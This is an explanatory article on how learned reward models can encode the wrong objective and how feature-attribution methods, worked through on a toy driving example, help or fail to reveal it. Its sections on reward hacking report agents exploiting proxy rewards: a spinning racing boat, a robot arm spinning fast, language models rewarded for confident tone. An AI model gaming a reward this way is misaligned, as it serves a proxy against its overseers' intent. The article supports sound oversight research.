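# Feature attribution for learned reward models, and whether it helps people detect a wrong objective

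## How a learned reward function can be wrong

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a numerical score to a situation or an answer. Developers train an AI system to get high scores, so if the model rewards the wrong thing, the system learns the wrong thing. Feature attribution methods estimate how much each part of a model's input contributed to one of its outputs. Applied to a reward model, they might let a person notice that the score rises with something that shouldn't matter, perhaps before anyone has trained a system on that model. Whether people notice depends in part on how the reward is wrong, and a learned reward can be wrong in several different ways.

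Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a new state follows. A reward function assigns a number to each state or transition, and the agent tries to maximize the total. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, illustrate this with a household robot whose policy is the list of rooms it cleans. If the rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 2 and 3, a robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen collects 4.

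One can write down the reward for three rooms, but Abbeel and Ng pointed out in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that it is hard to specify how the different things a driver cares about trade off against each other. So developers learn the reward from data and hope the result is close to the intended reward, the one that would express what they want.

### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

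A reward function can be learned from a record of an expert doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour is the best available. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, which reduces the problem to finding the weights.

The other source is judgement. A person sees two stretches of behaviour, or two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. To turn these choices into a reward, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

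P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is still the most common objective for reward models. To build a reward model for language models, developers often replace the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes.

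A and B are stretches of behaviour, and r(A) is the sum of the rewards at all the steps in A. The person chooses between A and B as wholes and doesn't label individual steps, so the training procedure has to infer which features, at which moments, led to the choice. Much of the error in learned reward functions comes from this inference.

### Why the data leave the reward open

Only the difference r(A) − r(B) enters the formula, so scores of 12 and 11 fit the choices exactly as well as 2 and 1. This ambiguity is harmless because the ranking of answers stays the same. Demonstrations constrain the reward less. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour equally good, so it fits any demonstration. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called this problem degeneracy and proposed picking the reward that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from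 its alternatives. This heuristic is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen reward is the intended one.

The problem remains even with unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies what stays ambiguous. Much of the ambiguity is harmless, because many reward functions have the same best policies, and most kinds of data are enough to find a best policy in the environment they came from. The ambiguity becomes harmful when the environment changes, since comparisons give no information about transitions that could not occur in training. Demonstrations can constrain the reward even less. If the reward may depend on the state an action leads to, they leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever an action has different effects in the new environment.

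*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) uses a driving example to motivate a procedure in which a human tester judges explanations of a learned reward. In the example, a car learns its reward from records of human driving. The driver in the records always stops when a person crosses the road with dogs. The records contain no dog by itself, because dogs seldom walk the streets alone. Four reward functions fit these records equally well, and the table applies each of them to cases outside the records.

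| What the reward favours | Person with dogs (in the record) | Person alone | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping for people | stop | stop | drive on | drive on |
| Stopping for people who have dogs with them | stop | drive on | drive on | drive on |
| Stopping for people or dogs | stop | stop | stop | drive on |
| Stopping for any object | stop | stop | stop | stop |

The intended reward is the one for people or dogs. A learning algorithm with no other information may learn any of the four, and two of them give the car no incentive to stop for a stray dog.

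Collecting more driving data on the same streets would do little to help, because it would mostly add more people with dogs. Mahmud and colleagues varied the amount of data in their simulated tasks from 2 to 2,048 trajectories (recorded runs) and measured how well two existing methods ranked new runs. Accuracy stopped improving at 128 trajectories where the reward was a weighted sum of features, and at 1,024 where it was a neural network, plausibly because the extra runs held no information about the new situations. These are toy domains, and the exact figures will not carry over to larger ones, but the same explanation plausibly applies to them.

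### Three faults

It helps to separate three faults, because an overseer would have to look for each of them differently.

A spurious feature is a part of the input that correlates with the intended reward in the training data but isn't a reason for it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a car that learns from watching a human driver. An indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes. The light isn't the driver's reason for braking, but the learned reward comes to favour braking when it is on.

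A missing feature is one that matters to people but that the learned reward ignores. Sometimes the feature never varies in the data. Mahmud and colleagues tested a grid world in which lava is absent from all the training runs, so a reward function that ignores lava fits every one of them. In other cases the model has no access to the feature. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a simulated robot to feed a patient with a spoon, and left the food out of the reward model's inputs. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded in 4 per cent of attempts, compared with 97 per cent when the reward model's inputs included the food. A robot that also had no information about the food, but was trained on the intended reward, succeeded in 99 per cent. The robot therefore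 did not need that information to do the task, but the reward model needed it to learn what people wanted.

Finally, a reward model can use the right feature but give it the wrong sign or weight. In another version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues gave the reward model all the inputs it needed, including the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. In almost all training runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so its distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position (positive in front, negative behind) shrank together. The model learned to reward a lower signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The robot therefore received more reward for moving the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Deleting irrelevant inputs did not help, because the feature at fault was relevant.

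These faults can overlap. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts wrong rewards differently, into three types: misweighting, where the proxy includes the right factors but in the wrong proportion; ontological error, where it uses the wrong measure for a concept; and wrong scope, as when a city monitors speed only on highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. The signed distance could count as misweighting or as ontological error. A reward function can also have several faults at once, and some come from the people who supply the data. A labeller may reward a confident tone even in a wrong answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, and more labels from the same person would only reinforce the error.

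### Why a good test score does not rule the faults out

A reward model can score well on the usual test, accuracy on data held back from training, and still produce robots that fail at their task. Tien and colleagues trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 comparisons for each. A known reward function, rather than people, chose the better run in each comparison. For reaching a target, the models picked the better run in 96.6 per cent of held-back comparisons, but robots trained on these learned rewards succeeded in only 10 per cent of attempts, compared with 83 per cent for robots trained on the intended reward. The corresponding figures were 97.6, 60 and 99 per cent for feeding, and 92.8, 1 and 97 per cent for scratching an itch.

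In the reaching task, states with high reward in the training data had slightly higher joint speeds on average, so the model learned a small positive weight on speed. This weight hardly affected any comparison within the range of speeds in the data, and the held-back comparisons came from the same range. But the agent was trained to raise the model's score, and it learned to fold its arm and spin so fast that the weight on speed mattered more than everything the model had learned about reaching the target. Higher test accuracy did not reliably mean a better reward. Some models with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than models that had 98.5 per cent accuracy and were trained on less data.

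These 2022 simulations were small and used artificial preferences, but the pattern has since appeared at a much larger scale. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large language and multimodal models, describes the exploitation of surface features, such as length and agreement with the user, as the most common form of reward hacking.

### Reward hacking

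A proxy reward agrees with the intended reward on the training data but depends on something else. Reward hacking occurs when training on a proxy reward produces a policy that does well by the proxy and poorly by the intended reward. In a much-cited case, a boat in a racing game spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

Skalse and colleagues defined the idea formally. Two reward functions are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite order. Suppose the household robot's three rooms matter equally, but the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, 1 to 0, while the intended reward ranks it below, 1 to 2. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such pair exists. An incomplete reward can therefore be safe if the things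 it omits do not together outweigh any one thing it includes. But if the agent can also choose among its actions at random, with any probabilities, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically.

Nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable, so hackability cannot distinguish harmless proxies from dangerous ones. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) raises this objection, arguing that hackability does not determine whether the policy that training actually produces is beneficial or detrimental. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) ties the problem more closely to training. In its account, the proxy is correlated with the intended reward under the developers' starting policy, and harm occurs when optimisation breaks that correlation and leaves people worse off than they were under the starting policy.

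For a spurious feature the mechanism fits in one line. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is a spurious feature, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned. Let α be 0.8, which sounds respectable, and let s be a confident tone. A modest answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0 scores 0.72. A confident answer with q = 0.7 and s = 1 scores 0.76 and wins. When most answers differ widely in quality and little in tone, such a reward ranks them well. Training changes the mix, because tone is often the cheaper thing to improve.

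### Why inspect the reward and not only the agent

The obvious alternative is to train an agent and watch what it does. But Michaud and colleagues stress that bad behaviour has two possible causes. Either the reward is wrong, or training failed to find a good policy for a correct reward. Tien and colleagues could tell these apart. In the reaching task, the spinning robot scored 45.0 under their learned reward and the competent one scored 3.4, while under the intended reward they scored −42.7 and −5.6. Training had found a policy that scored well on the learned reward, so the reward was wrong. But this comparison requires a competent agent and a known intended reward, and people learn rewards when they cannot write the intended one down. Watching the agent also reveals a fault only after someone has trained it, and some faults only after someone has deployed it.

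Michaud and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that objectives may be simpler than the behaviour that serves them. They borrowed an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but can predict that they will arrive at the airport. They expected this difference in complexity to grow, because human objectives should become more complex slowly, if at all, while the methods of capable agents could become more complex quickly. Ng and Russell had made a similar point earlier, calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

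The conjecture is plausible for objectives as people would state them, but less clearly true of the networks trained to represent them. A reward model built from a pretrained language model is very large, and its computation may be complex even if the developers' aim is simple. Michaud and colleagues supported the conjecture with an analogy and did not test it with measurements. The argument from the two causes of failure does not depend on the conjecture.

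An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. Tien and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which this happened because of correlations in the training environments. Inspecting the reward therefore can't rule out a wrong goal in the agent, but it is still needed, because watching the agent isn't enough to tell whether the reward is correct. The overseer, the person who must decide whether a reward model is fit to train an agent, needs to know whether the reward depends on the right things, in the right direction, in situations not yet seen.

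## Computing what the reward at one state depends on

A reward model gives a reward R(s, a, s′) to a transition from state s to next state s′ under action a. The transition is a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ, which may be a dozen measurements from a robot's joints or several thousand pixels. A feature attribution method gives each of these numbers a score for its share in the reward. The scores are a local explanation, meaning that they describe the reward at this transition, and the reward may depend on other things elsewhere.

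The methods define a "share" in different ways, and the definition can decide whether an overseer sees a fault. A small invented example makes this concrete (its arithmetic is illustrative and comes from no published source). Take again the car whose training records showed people crossing the road only with dogs. Let h be 1 if there is a human on the road and 0 otherwise, let d be 1 if there is a dog and 0 otherwise, and suppose that the car drives on without stopping. Two possible rewards are:

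Rule A: R = −10hd

Rule B: R = −10(h + d − hd)

Rule A penalises the car only when a human and a dog are both present. Rule B penalises it when either is present, which is what people want. Both rules give −10 when h = d = 1, the situation in the records, and 0 on an empty road. They differ when only the human or only the dog is present, and the records contain neither case. The overseer looks at a model's reward for h = d = 1 and wants to know which of the two rules the model has learned.

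### Gradients

The gradient ∂R/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the reward changes when feature i changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. For a neural network, a single backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the gradients for all the features. When the input is an image, these gradients form a saliency map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives two versions of the map, one with the signed gradient and one with its absolute value |∂R/∂xᵢ|.

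When a dog is present (d = 1), the gradient for h is −10d = −10 under Rule A and −10(1 − d) = 0 under Rule B. Both rules are symmetric in h and d, so d gets the same values. Gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂R/∂xᵢ, multiplies each gradient by the value of its feature. Both features equal 1 here, so the results are still −10 and 0.

Gradients are easiest to interpret when the reward is linear, R = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + c. The gradient for feature i is then wᵢ in every state, so the gradients at a single transition describe the whole reward except the constant c. People often debug linear models by multiplying each weight by the value of its feature, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats gradient times input as the natural counterpart for a neural network.

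The gradient can miss a feature's effect where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though the output is 1 rather than 0 only because of x. A reward that rises as a robot nears its target and then levels off would have the same problem. Close to the target, the distance would appear not to matter.

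Gradients can also be unreliable for features that are either 0 or 1, because they depend on what the network computes between those values, where there are no training examples. The function R = −10h²d² agrees with Rule A in all four possible situations, yet its gradient at h = d = 1 is −20 per feature. A network could have learned either function, since both fit the data equally well. For such features it is safer to switch the value and recompute the reward.

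### Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion does this. It replaces one part of the input and records how far the reward moves:

attribution to i = R(x) − R(x with feature i replaced)

The overseer must decide what counts as removing part of a state. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) took pieces off the board to explain a chess program's moves. They describe earlier work that blurred small regions of the screen to explain agents playing Atari games. Both cases concern an agent's estimates of how well it will do, but the calculation is the same for a reward.

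Under Rule A, removing the human changes the reward from −10 to 0, so the human's attribution is −10, and so is the dog's. Under Rule B, removing the human changes nothing because the dog is still there, so both attributions are 0. These attributions are not shares of a total, since they add up to −20 under Rule A, twice the actual reward, and to 0 under Rule B.

Removal distinguishes the two rules, but an overseer could easily misinterpret the result. Someone who takes a zero to mean that the feature is irrelevant would think that Rule B ignores both people and dogs, and that Rule A properly accounts for them. They would then approve Rule A instead of Rule B, which is the correct rule.

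The remedy is to also remove both features at once, which moves the reward by −10 under either rule. If removing either feature alone has the same effect, the penalty requires both (Rule A). If only removing both has an effect, either feature is enough to trigger the penalty (Rule B). With two features, this amounts to checking all four combinations, so no attribution method is needed. With fifty features, there are over a thousand pairs, and the overseer has to guess which ones to try.

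On images, the same issue arises in choosing the size of the blur. Michaud and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, to Atari screens of 84 by 84 pixels, with a width parameter of σ = 3. They suggest thinking of the blur as removing information about exactly where things are and, since each input stacked four successive frames, how they move. If the car's reward model received a photograph, a blur covering only the person or only the dog would leave the map blank under Rule B, while one large enough to hide both would produce a strong response under either rule. So it makes sense to try several sizes. A blur also has no effect on a patch of uniform colour, so the map will show an evenly grey road surface as unimportant even if the reward depends on it.

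Occlusion needs one run of the model per altered copy, so centring a blur on every pixel of an 84 by 84 screen takes 7,056 runs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant that needs fewer runs because it applies the blur once per group of 5 pixels, and it still gives good maps.

### Sharing out the difference from a baseline

Two other methods compare the input x with a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of whatever interests the overseer. They divide the difference R(x) − R(b) among the features so that the parts add up to it exactly, a property called completeness.

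Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients on the way:

attribution to i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂R/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

The variable t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the baseline is the empty road (0, 0), so the line passes through the points (t, t). The gradient for h there is −10t under Rule A and −10(1 − t) under Rule B. The first grows in size along the line and the second shrinks, but both average −5, so each feature gets −5 under both rules.

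A program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the true difference, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to R(x) − R(b), and using more points if they don't. The method works on the flat function above, where it attributes the full 1 to x from a baseline of 0.

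Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one by one, noting how much the reward changes at each switch. The result depends on the order, so average over all orders:

attribution to i = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and v(S) is the reward when the features in S have their actual values and the others keep their baseline values. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in S come before i.

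With two features there are only two orders. Under Rule A, if the human is added first, nothing changes, and adding the dog then lowers the reward by 10. In the other order, the dog changes nothing and the human lowers the reward by 10. Each feature therefore averages −5. Under Rule B, whichever feature is added first lowers the reward by 10 and the second changes nothing, so each again averages −5. Because the attributions are the same for both rules, they don't show whether the penalty came with the first feature or the second.

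Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here because of the symmetry, but they can disagree in other cases. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, the smaller number, while Shapley values split the credit equally. They considered the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

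Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the reward for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n features, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible for more than about 20 features. Sampling random orders of the features gives an estimate whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, but each order takes about n runs of the model.

### Choosing the baseline

An overseer can learn more from both methods by changing the baseline. Sarpong and Commey work through the product x₁x₂, which is Rule A without its factor of −10, and show that moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) shifts all the credit to x₂. In the driving example, (1, 0) is a person alone. With this baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the human 0 and the dog −10 under Rule A, because the penalty applies only once the dog appears. Under Rule B they give 0 to both, because a person alone already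 earns the full penalty. The attributions now distinguish the two rules. However, the human's 0 under Rule A doesn't mean the rule ignores humans, since the human was already in the baseline and there was no change to attribute.

The same thing happens with images. A black image is a common baseline, and integrated gradients assign zero attribution to every pixel that is also black in the input. If a reward model's output depends on a dark obstacle, the attribution map may therefore omit the obstacle.

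Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores close to zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. The first condition suits classifiers, where a score near zero means the network has detected no sign of the class. It doesn't suit reward models trained on comparisons as well, because comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so a score of zero has no particular meaning. The overseer therefore has to choose the baseline for what it depicts. An empty road is a sensible choice for a question about what is on the road, while a person without a dog is better for a question about the dog.

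Researchers also disagree about what it means for a feature to be absent. The calculations above set missing features to their baseline values, which Sarpong and Commey class as an interventional approach. The conditional approach instead averages the model's output over inputs in the data that have the same values for the features still present. Its supporters object that interventions can produce inputs that never occur, for which the model's output may be meaningless.

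The conditional approach is poorly suited to finding a wrong reward because it uses only the model's outputs on inputs that occur in the data, where a proxy reward agrees with the intended one. Suppose half the records show a person with a dog and the other half an empty road. Under both Rule A and Rule B, the average reward is −5, and the expected reward falls to −10 once a human is known to be present, because that implies a dog as well. Each feature therefore gets −2.5 under both rules, and no choice of input would separate them. An overseer looking for this kind of fault has to examine situations outside the data, such as a dog alone, which is unusual in the records but could easily appear on a road. The objection about strange inputs still partly holds, because the middle of the integrated-gradients path contains a half-present human and a half-present dog. No real scene could look like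 that, and a network's output for it may be a poor guide to how the network scores real scenes.

### Fitting a simple model around the input

LIME looks at many altered copies of the input and summarises the results with a linear formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for classifiers, and it needs only the model's outputs, so it works on a reward model too. The program first describes the input as a list of components that can be on or off, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in a picture. It then makes copies with random components switched off, runs the model on each, and weights each copy by its closeness to the original. Finally it looks for the weights w₁, …, wₙ and the constant c that make this sum as small as possible:

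Σ π(z) × (R(z) − c − w₁z₁ − … − wₙzₙ)², with π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, D is its distance from the original and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The fitted weights are the attributions. The program keeps only a few components so that people can understand the attributions.

The driving example has only four copies. If all four have equal weight, the slope for h is the average reward with a human minus the average reward without one. This slope is −5 − 0 = −5 under Rule A and −10 − (−5) = −5 under Rule B, so LIME cannot distinguish the rules with these weights.

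If closer copies count for more, with weight 1 for the original, ½ for each copy with one feature removed and ¼ for the empty road, the slopes become −6.67 per feature for Rule A and −3.33 for Rule B. These weights correspond to σ of about 1.2 if D² is the number of features removed. In general, if each removal multiplies the weight by u, the slopes are −10/(1 + u) for Rule A and −10u/(1 + u) for Rule B. As u falls towards zero, they approach −10 and 0, the results of removing one feature at a time. At u = 1 both slopes are −5, which is also the value that integrated gradients and Shapley values give with the empty road as the baseline.

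Whether LIME separates the rules thus depends on the size of the neighbourhood, and no value of σ is correct in itself. The result also depends on the constant c, which Ribeiro and colleagues leave out of their linear formula. Without c, and with equal weight on all four copies, the slopes are −3.33 for Rule A and −6.67 for Rule B, the reverse of the weighted result above.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear formula fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. In the equal-weight fit with a constant, the formula is off by 2.5 at all four points and accounts for two thirds of the variance, under either rule. An overseer would learn from this that the features interact, but not how. Some behaviour cannot be explained by any fit of this kind. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, which no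 list of present and absent patches can explain. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random choice of copies is another source of error, so two runs on the same input may give different weights.

A variant, KernelSHAP, uses the same kind of fit to compute Shapley values. According to *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), the main difference is that LIME bases its weights on a distance chosen by rule of thumb, while KernelSHAP takes them from game theory. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) extends the comparison to eight methods, including all those described here except exact Shapley values. It shows that all eight approximate the model around the input and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error.

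### What the numbers reveal about the two rules

The table collects the results for h = d = 1. Each cell gives the attribution to the human and then to the dog.

| Method | Rule A | Rule B | Cost with n features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or gradient × input | −10, −10 | 0, 0 | one backward pass |
| Removing one feature | −10, −10 | 0, 0 | n + 1 runs of the model |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | usually 20 to 300 gradients |
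| Shapley values from (0, 0) | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 2ⁿ runs if exact |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values from (1, 0) | 0, −10 | 0, 0 | as from (0, 0) |
| LIME, equal weights | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | one run per copy |
| LIME, closer copies count more | −6.67, −6.67 | −3.33, −3.33 | one run per copy |

All of these numbers are calculated correctly. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods disagree about the same output, the disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share the same baseline, path and way of altering the input. Otherwise, it reflects the difference in those choices. An overseer who sees −5 and −5 learns that the human and the dog together account for a penalty of 10 compared with an empty road, which is true under both rules. The overseer still can't tell from these numbers whether the car would stop for a stray dog.

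Gradients and removal separate the two rules here, but only for someone who already has both rules in mind and knows what each would produce, so this example doesn't show that they are better than the baseline methods. A zero from gradients or removal could mean that the model ignores the feature, that another feature is enough on its own, or that the reward has levelled off. The baseline methods rule out some of these explanations because completeness requires their attributions to add up to the whole difference in reward from the baseline, but they also give zero to features that match the baseline.

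The missing quantity is the interaction, which can be computed directly as R(1, 1) − R(1, 0) − R(0, 1) + R(0, 0). It is −10 for Rule A and +10 for Rule B, so its sign identifies the rule. Sarpong and Commey describe extensions that score pairs of features, including the Shapley-Taylor index and Integrated Hessians. The obstacle is the number of pairs, which is 66 for a robot with 12 measurements but nearly 25 million for an 84 by 84 pixel screen.

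### Attributing to the state, the action or the next state

Because a reward can depend on s, a and s′, an overseer also has to decide which of them to vary. Consecutive states are usually almost identical, so a network can often get the same information from either one. In a grid world that Michaud and colleagues studied, the environment's own reward depended on whether the agent's position in s′ matched the goal's position in s. The gradient of the learned reward was far larger with respect to s′ than to s, which first suggested that the network was computing something else. They could see this difference only because they drew separate maps for the two states.

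Separate maps can be misleading when the same object appears in both states. If the object's presence in either state is enough for the network, removing it from one may change nothing, just as removing the human changes nothing under Rule B. Removing a dog from only one state also creates a transition in which it vanishes mid-step. To test whether the dog matters at all, it is better to delete it from both s and s′.

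Some of what the maps show does not affect behaviour. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Michaud and colleagues recall the well-known result that this leaves the best policy unchanged. But shaping also adds γ times the gradient of Φ to the map for s′ and subtracts the gradient of Φ from the map for s. Two rewards that lead to the same behaviour can therefore have quite different attributions, and strong colours in both maps may reflect terms that partly cancel over a sequence of steps.

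If actions are separate options, such as stopping and driving on, a gradient with respect to the action has little meaning because there is nothing halfway between them. The overseer can instead compute the difference R(s, drive on) − R(s, stop) and attribute it to the features of the state. For gradients, removal, integrated gradients and Shapley values, the attributions for the difference are the differences between the two actions' attributions. The result concerns the choice that the agent will face, so a feature that lowers the reward for both actions equally drops out.

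### Signs and units

Suppose that p is the distance a car has travelled, q is its distance from the nearest pedestrian, and a developer wants the reward R = 2p + 3q. The model has instead learned R = 2p − 3q, which rewards the car for driving close to people. The signed gradients are 2 and 3 for the intended reward and 2 and −3 for the learned one, but the absolute values are 2 and 3 for both. A map of absolute values would show that the reward depends on the distance to pedestrians, as the developer hoped, but not that the sign is wrong. A wrong sign also made the feeding robot push its spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

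Absolute values are common nonetheless. The gradient maps that Michaud and colleagues published show only magnitudes. Puri and colleagues compare their method with two earlier ones, one of which squares the change in the agent's estimate while the other keeps its sign. One reason to drop the sign is that neighbouring pixels often have gradients of opposite sign, which would cancel if averaged over a region. Averaging over many noisy copies of the input also gives a cleaner map. Sarpong and Commey note that the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, but the average of their absolute values isn't the gradient of any smoothed model.

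It isn't hard to keep the sign of each attribution and still draw a readable picture. Sundararajan and colleagues computed attributions for a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. They drew positive attributions in green and negative ones in red, which showed that the attributions were positive at the edges of lesions and negative inside them.

Raw gradients also depend on units. If q is in metres, its gradient is 3, and if the same reward takes q in centimetres, the gradient is 0.03. Changing the units of different features can therefore put a ranking by gradient in almost any order. Integrated gradients avoid this because the factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) grows as the gradient shrinks. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this invariance to units among the method's axioms. Its example is a model converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius, which should give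 the same attributions for the same temperatures. Gradient times input stays the same when the conversion only multiplies, as from metres to centimetres, but not when it also moves the zero point, as from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

### Matching the method to the input

For a short list of measurements, such as positions and speeds, signed gradients are a good place to start because they take little compute and fully describe how a linear reward depends on its features. If the gradients change from one state to another, the reward isn't linear, and the overseer should change features by realistic amounts and watch the reward. With up to about 20 features, the overseer can calculate exact Shapley values, but the intermediate results are more useful because they include the reward for every combination of present and absent features. In the driving example, the rule is obvious from those combinations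 but hidden in the Shapley values, which are averages. For features that can only be 0 or 1, the overseer should switch the value instead of using gradients.

For images, Michaud and colleagues recommended in 2020 choosing an attribution method by the scale of the relevant features. Raw gradients worked well in their grid worlds, which were images of 11 by 11 pixels where a single pixel could be the agent or the goal. In Atari games, the relevant objects cover blocks of neighbouring pixels and changing any one pixel may not matter, so they preferred a blur about the size of the objects. Integrated gradients and Shapley values did poorly in their setting. The basic calculations have not changed since, and the survey by Sarpong and Commey covers all of them. Where the overseer can edit the scene, deleting a whole object is better than blurring it because the altered input is still one that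 the model can process meaningfully. Puri and colleagues removed pieces from a chessboard for the same reason.

Image patches are also the usual components for LIME, which can be slow. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network, compared with under three seconds for a simpler model using 5,000 altered copies. Newer hardware will have cut these times, but not the number of runs. The division into patches also matters, because if the person and the dog fall into one patch, LIME gives them a single number.

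For text, the natural components are words or phrases. Gradients require the least computation. *GRAIL* (2026) multiplies them by the network's activations for each token (a word or piece of a word), a first-order approximation that requires less computation than integrated gradients. Shapley values over k tokens need 2ᵏ runs, so *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the related Owen values, which need only about k² runs. A baseline is harder to choose for text than for images. Sundararajan and colleagues replaced each word with a vector of zeros. This corresponds to no actual text but worked in their tests, apparently because training gives unimportant words small vectors. Deleting or masking a word leaves a broken sentence, and a reward model may lower its score because of the bad grammar rather than the missing content.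 Substituting a word that fits avoids this problem. For example, replacing "certainly" with "perhaps" tests the effect of a confident tone while keeping the sentence grammatical.

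## What an explanation of single states can miss

An attribution describes the reward at only one state, so an overseer who relies on it runs two risks. The attribution may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not match what the model computes at that state, or the reward may be wrong at another state that nobody inspected. Researchers have devised tests of faithfulness, mostly on image classifiers, but these tests do not remove the second risk, which depends on which states the overseer inspects.

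### Does the map depend on the model at all?

A saliency map can look right for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. An edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model, would outline a pedestrian in a road scene. An overseer who sees a saliency map do the same may wrongly conclude that the reward depends on pedestrians. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps from several popular methods with the output of an edge detector and found that some looked strikingly similar to it.

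They proposed two randomisation tests. The parameter test destroys what the network has learned and checks whether the map changes:

1. Compute the map for an input with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map for the same input again.
3. Work down through the network, randomising one more layer each time, until no learned weights remain.
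4. Compare each new map with the original.

This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. One measure of similarity was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues calculated it both with signed attributions and with their absolute values.

The data test shuffles the labels of the training images, so the labels are unrelated to what the images show. A second network trains on the shuffled data until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels, although it can only guess on new images. If its maps resemble those of the properly trained network, the method explains nothing about the relationship between images and labels. Both tests should carry over to reward models. For the data test, a developer could flip a coin to decide which answer in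 each comparison is labelled as preferred.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random.

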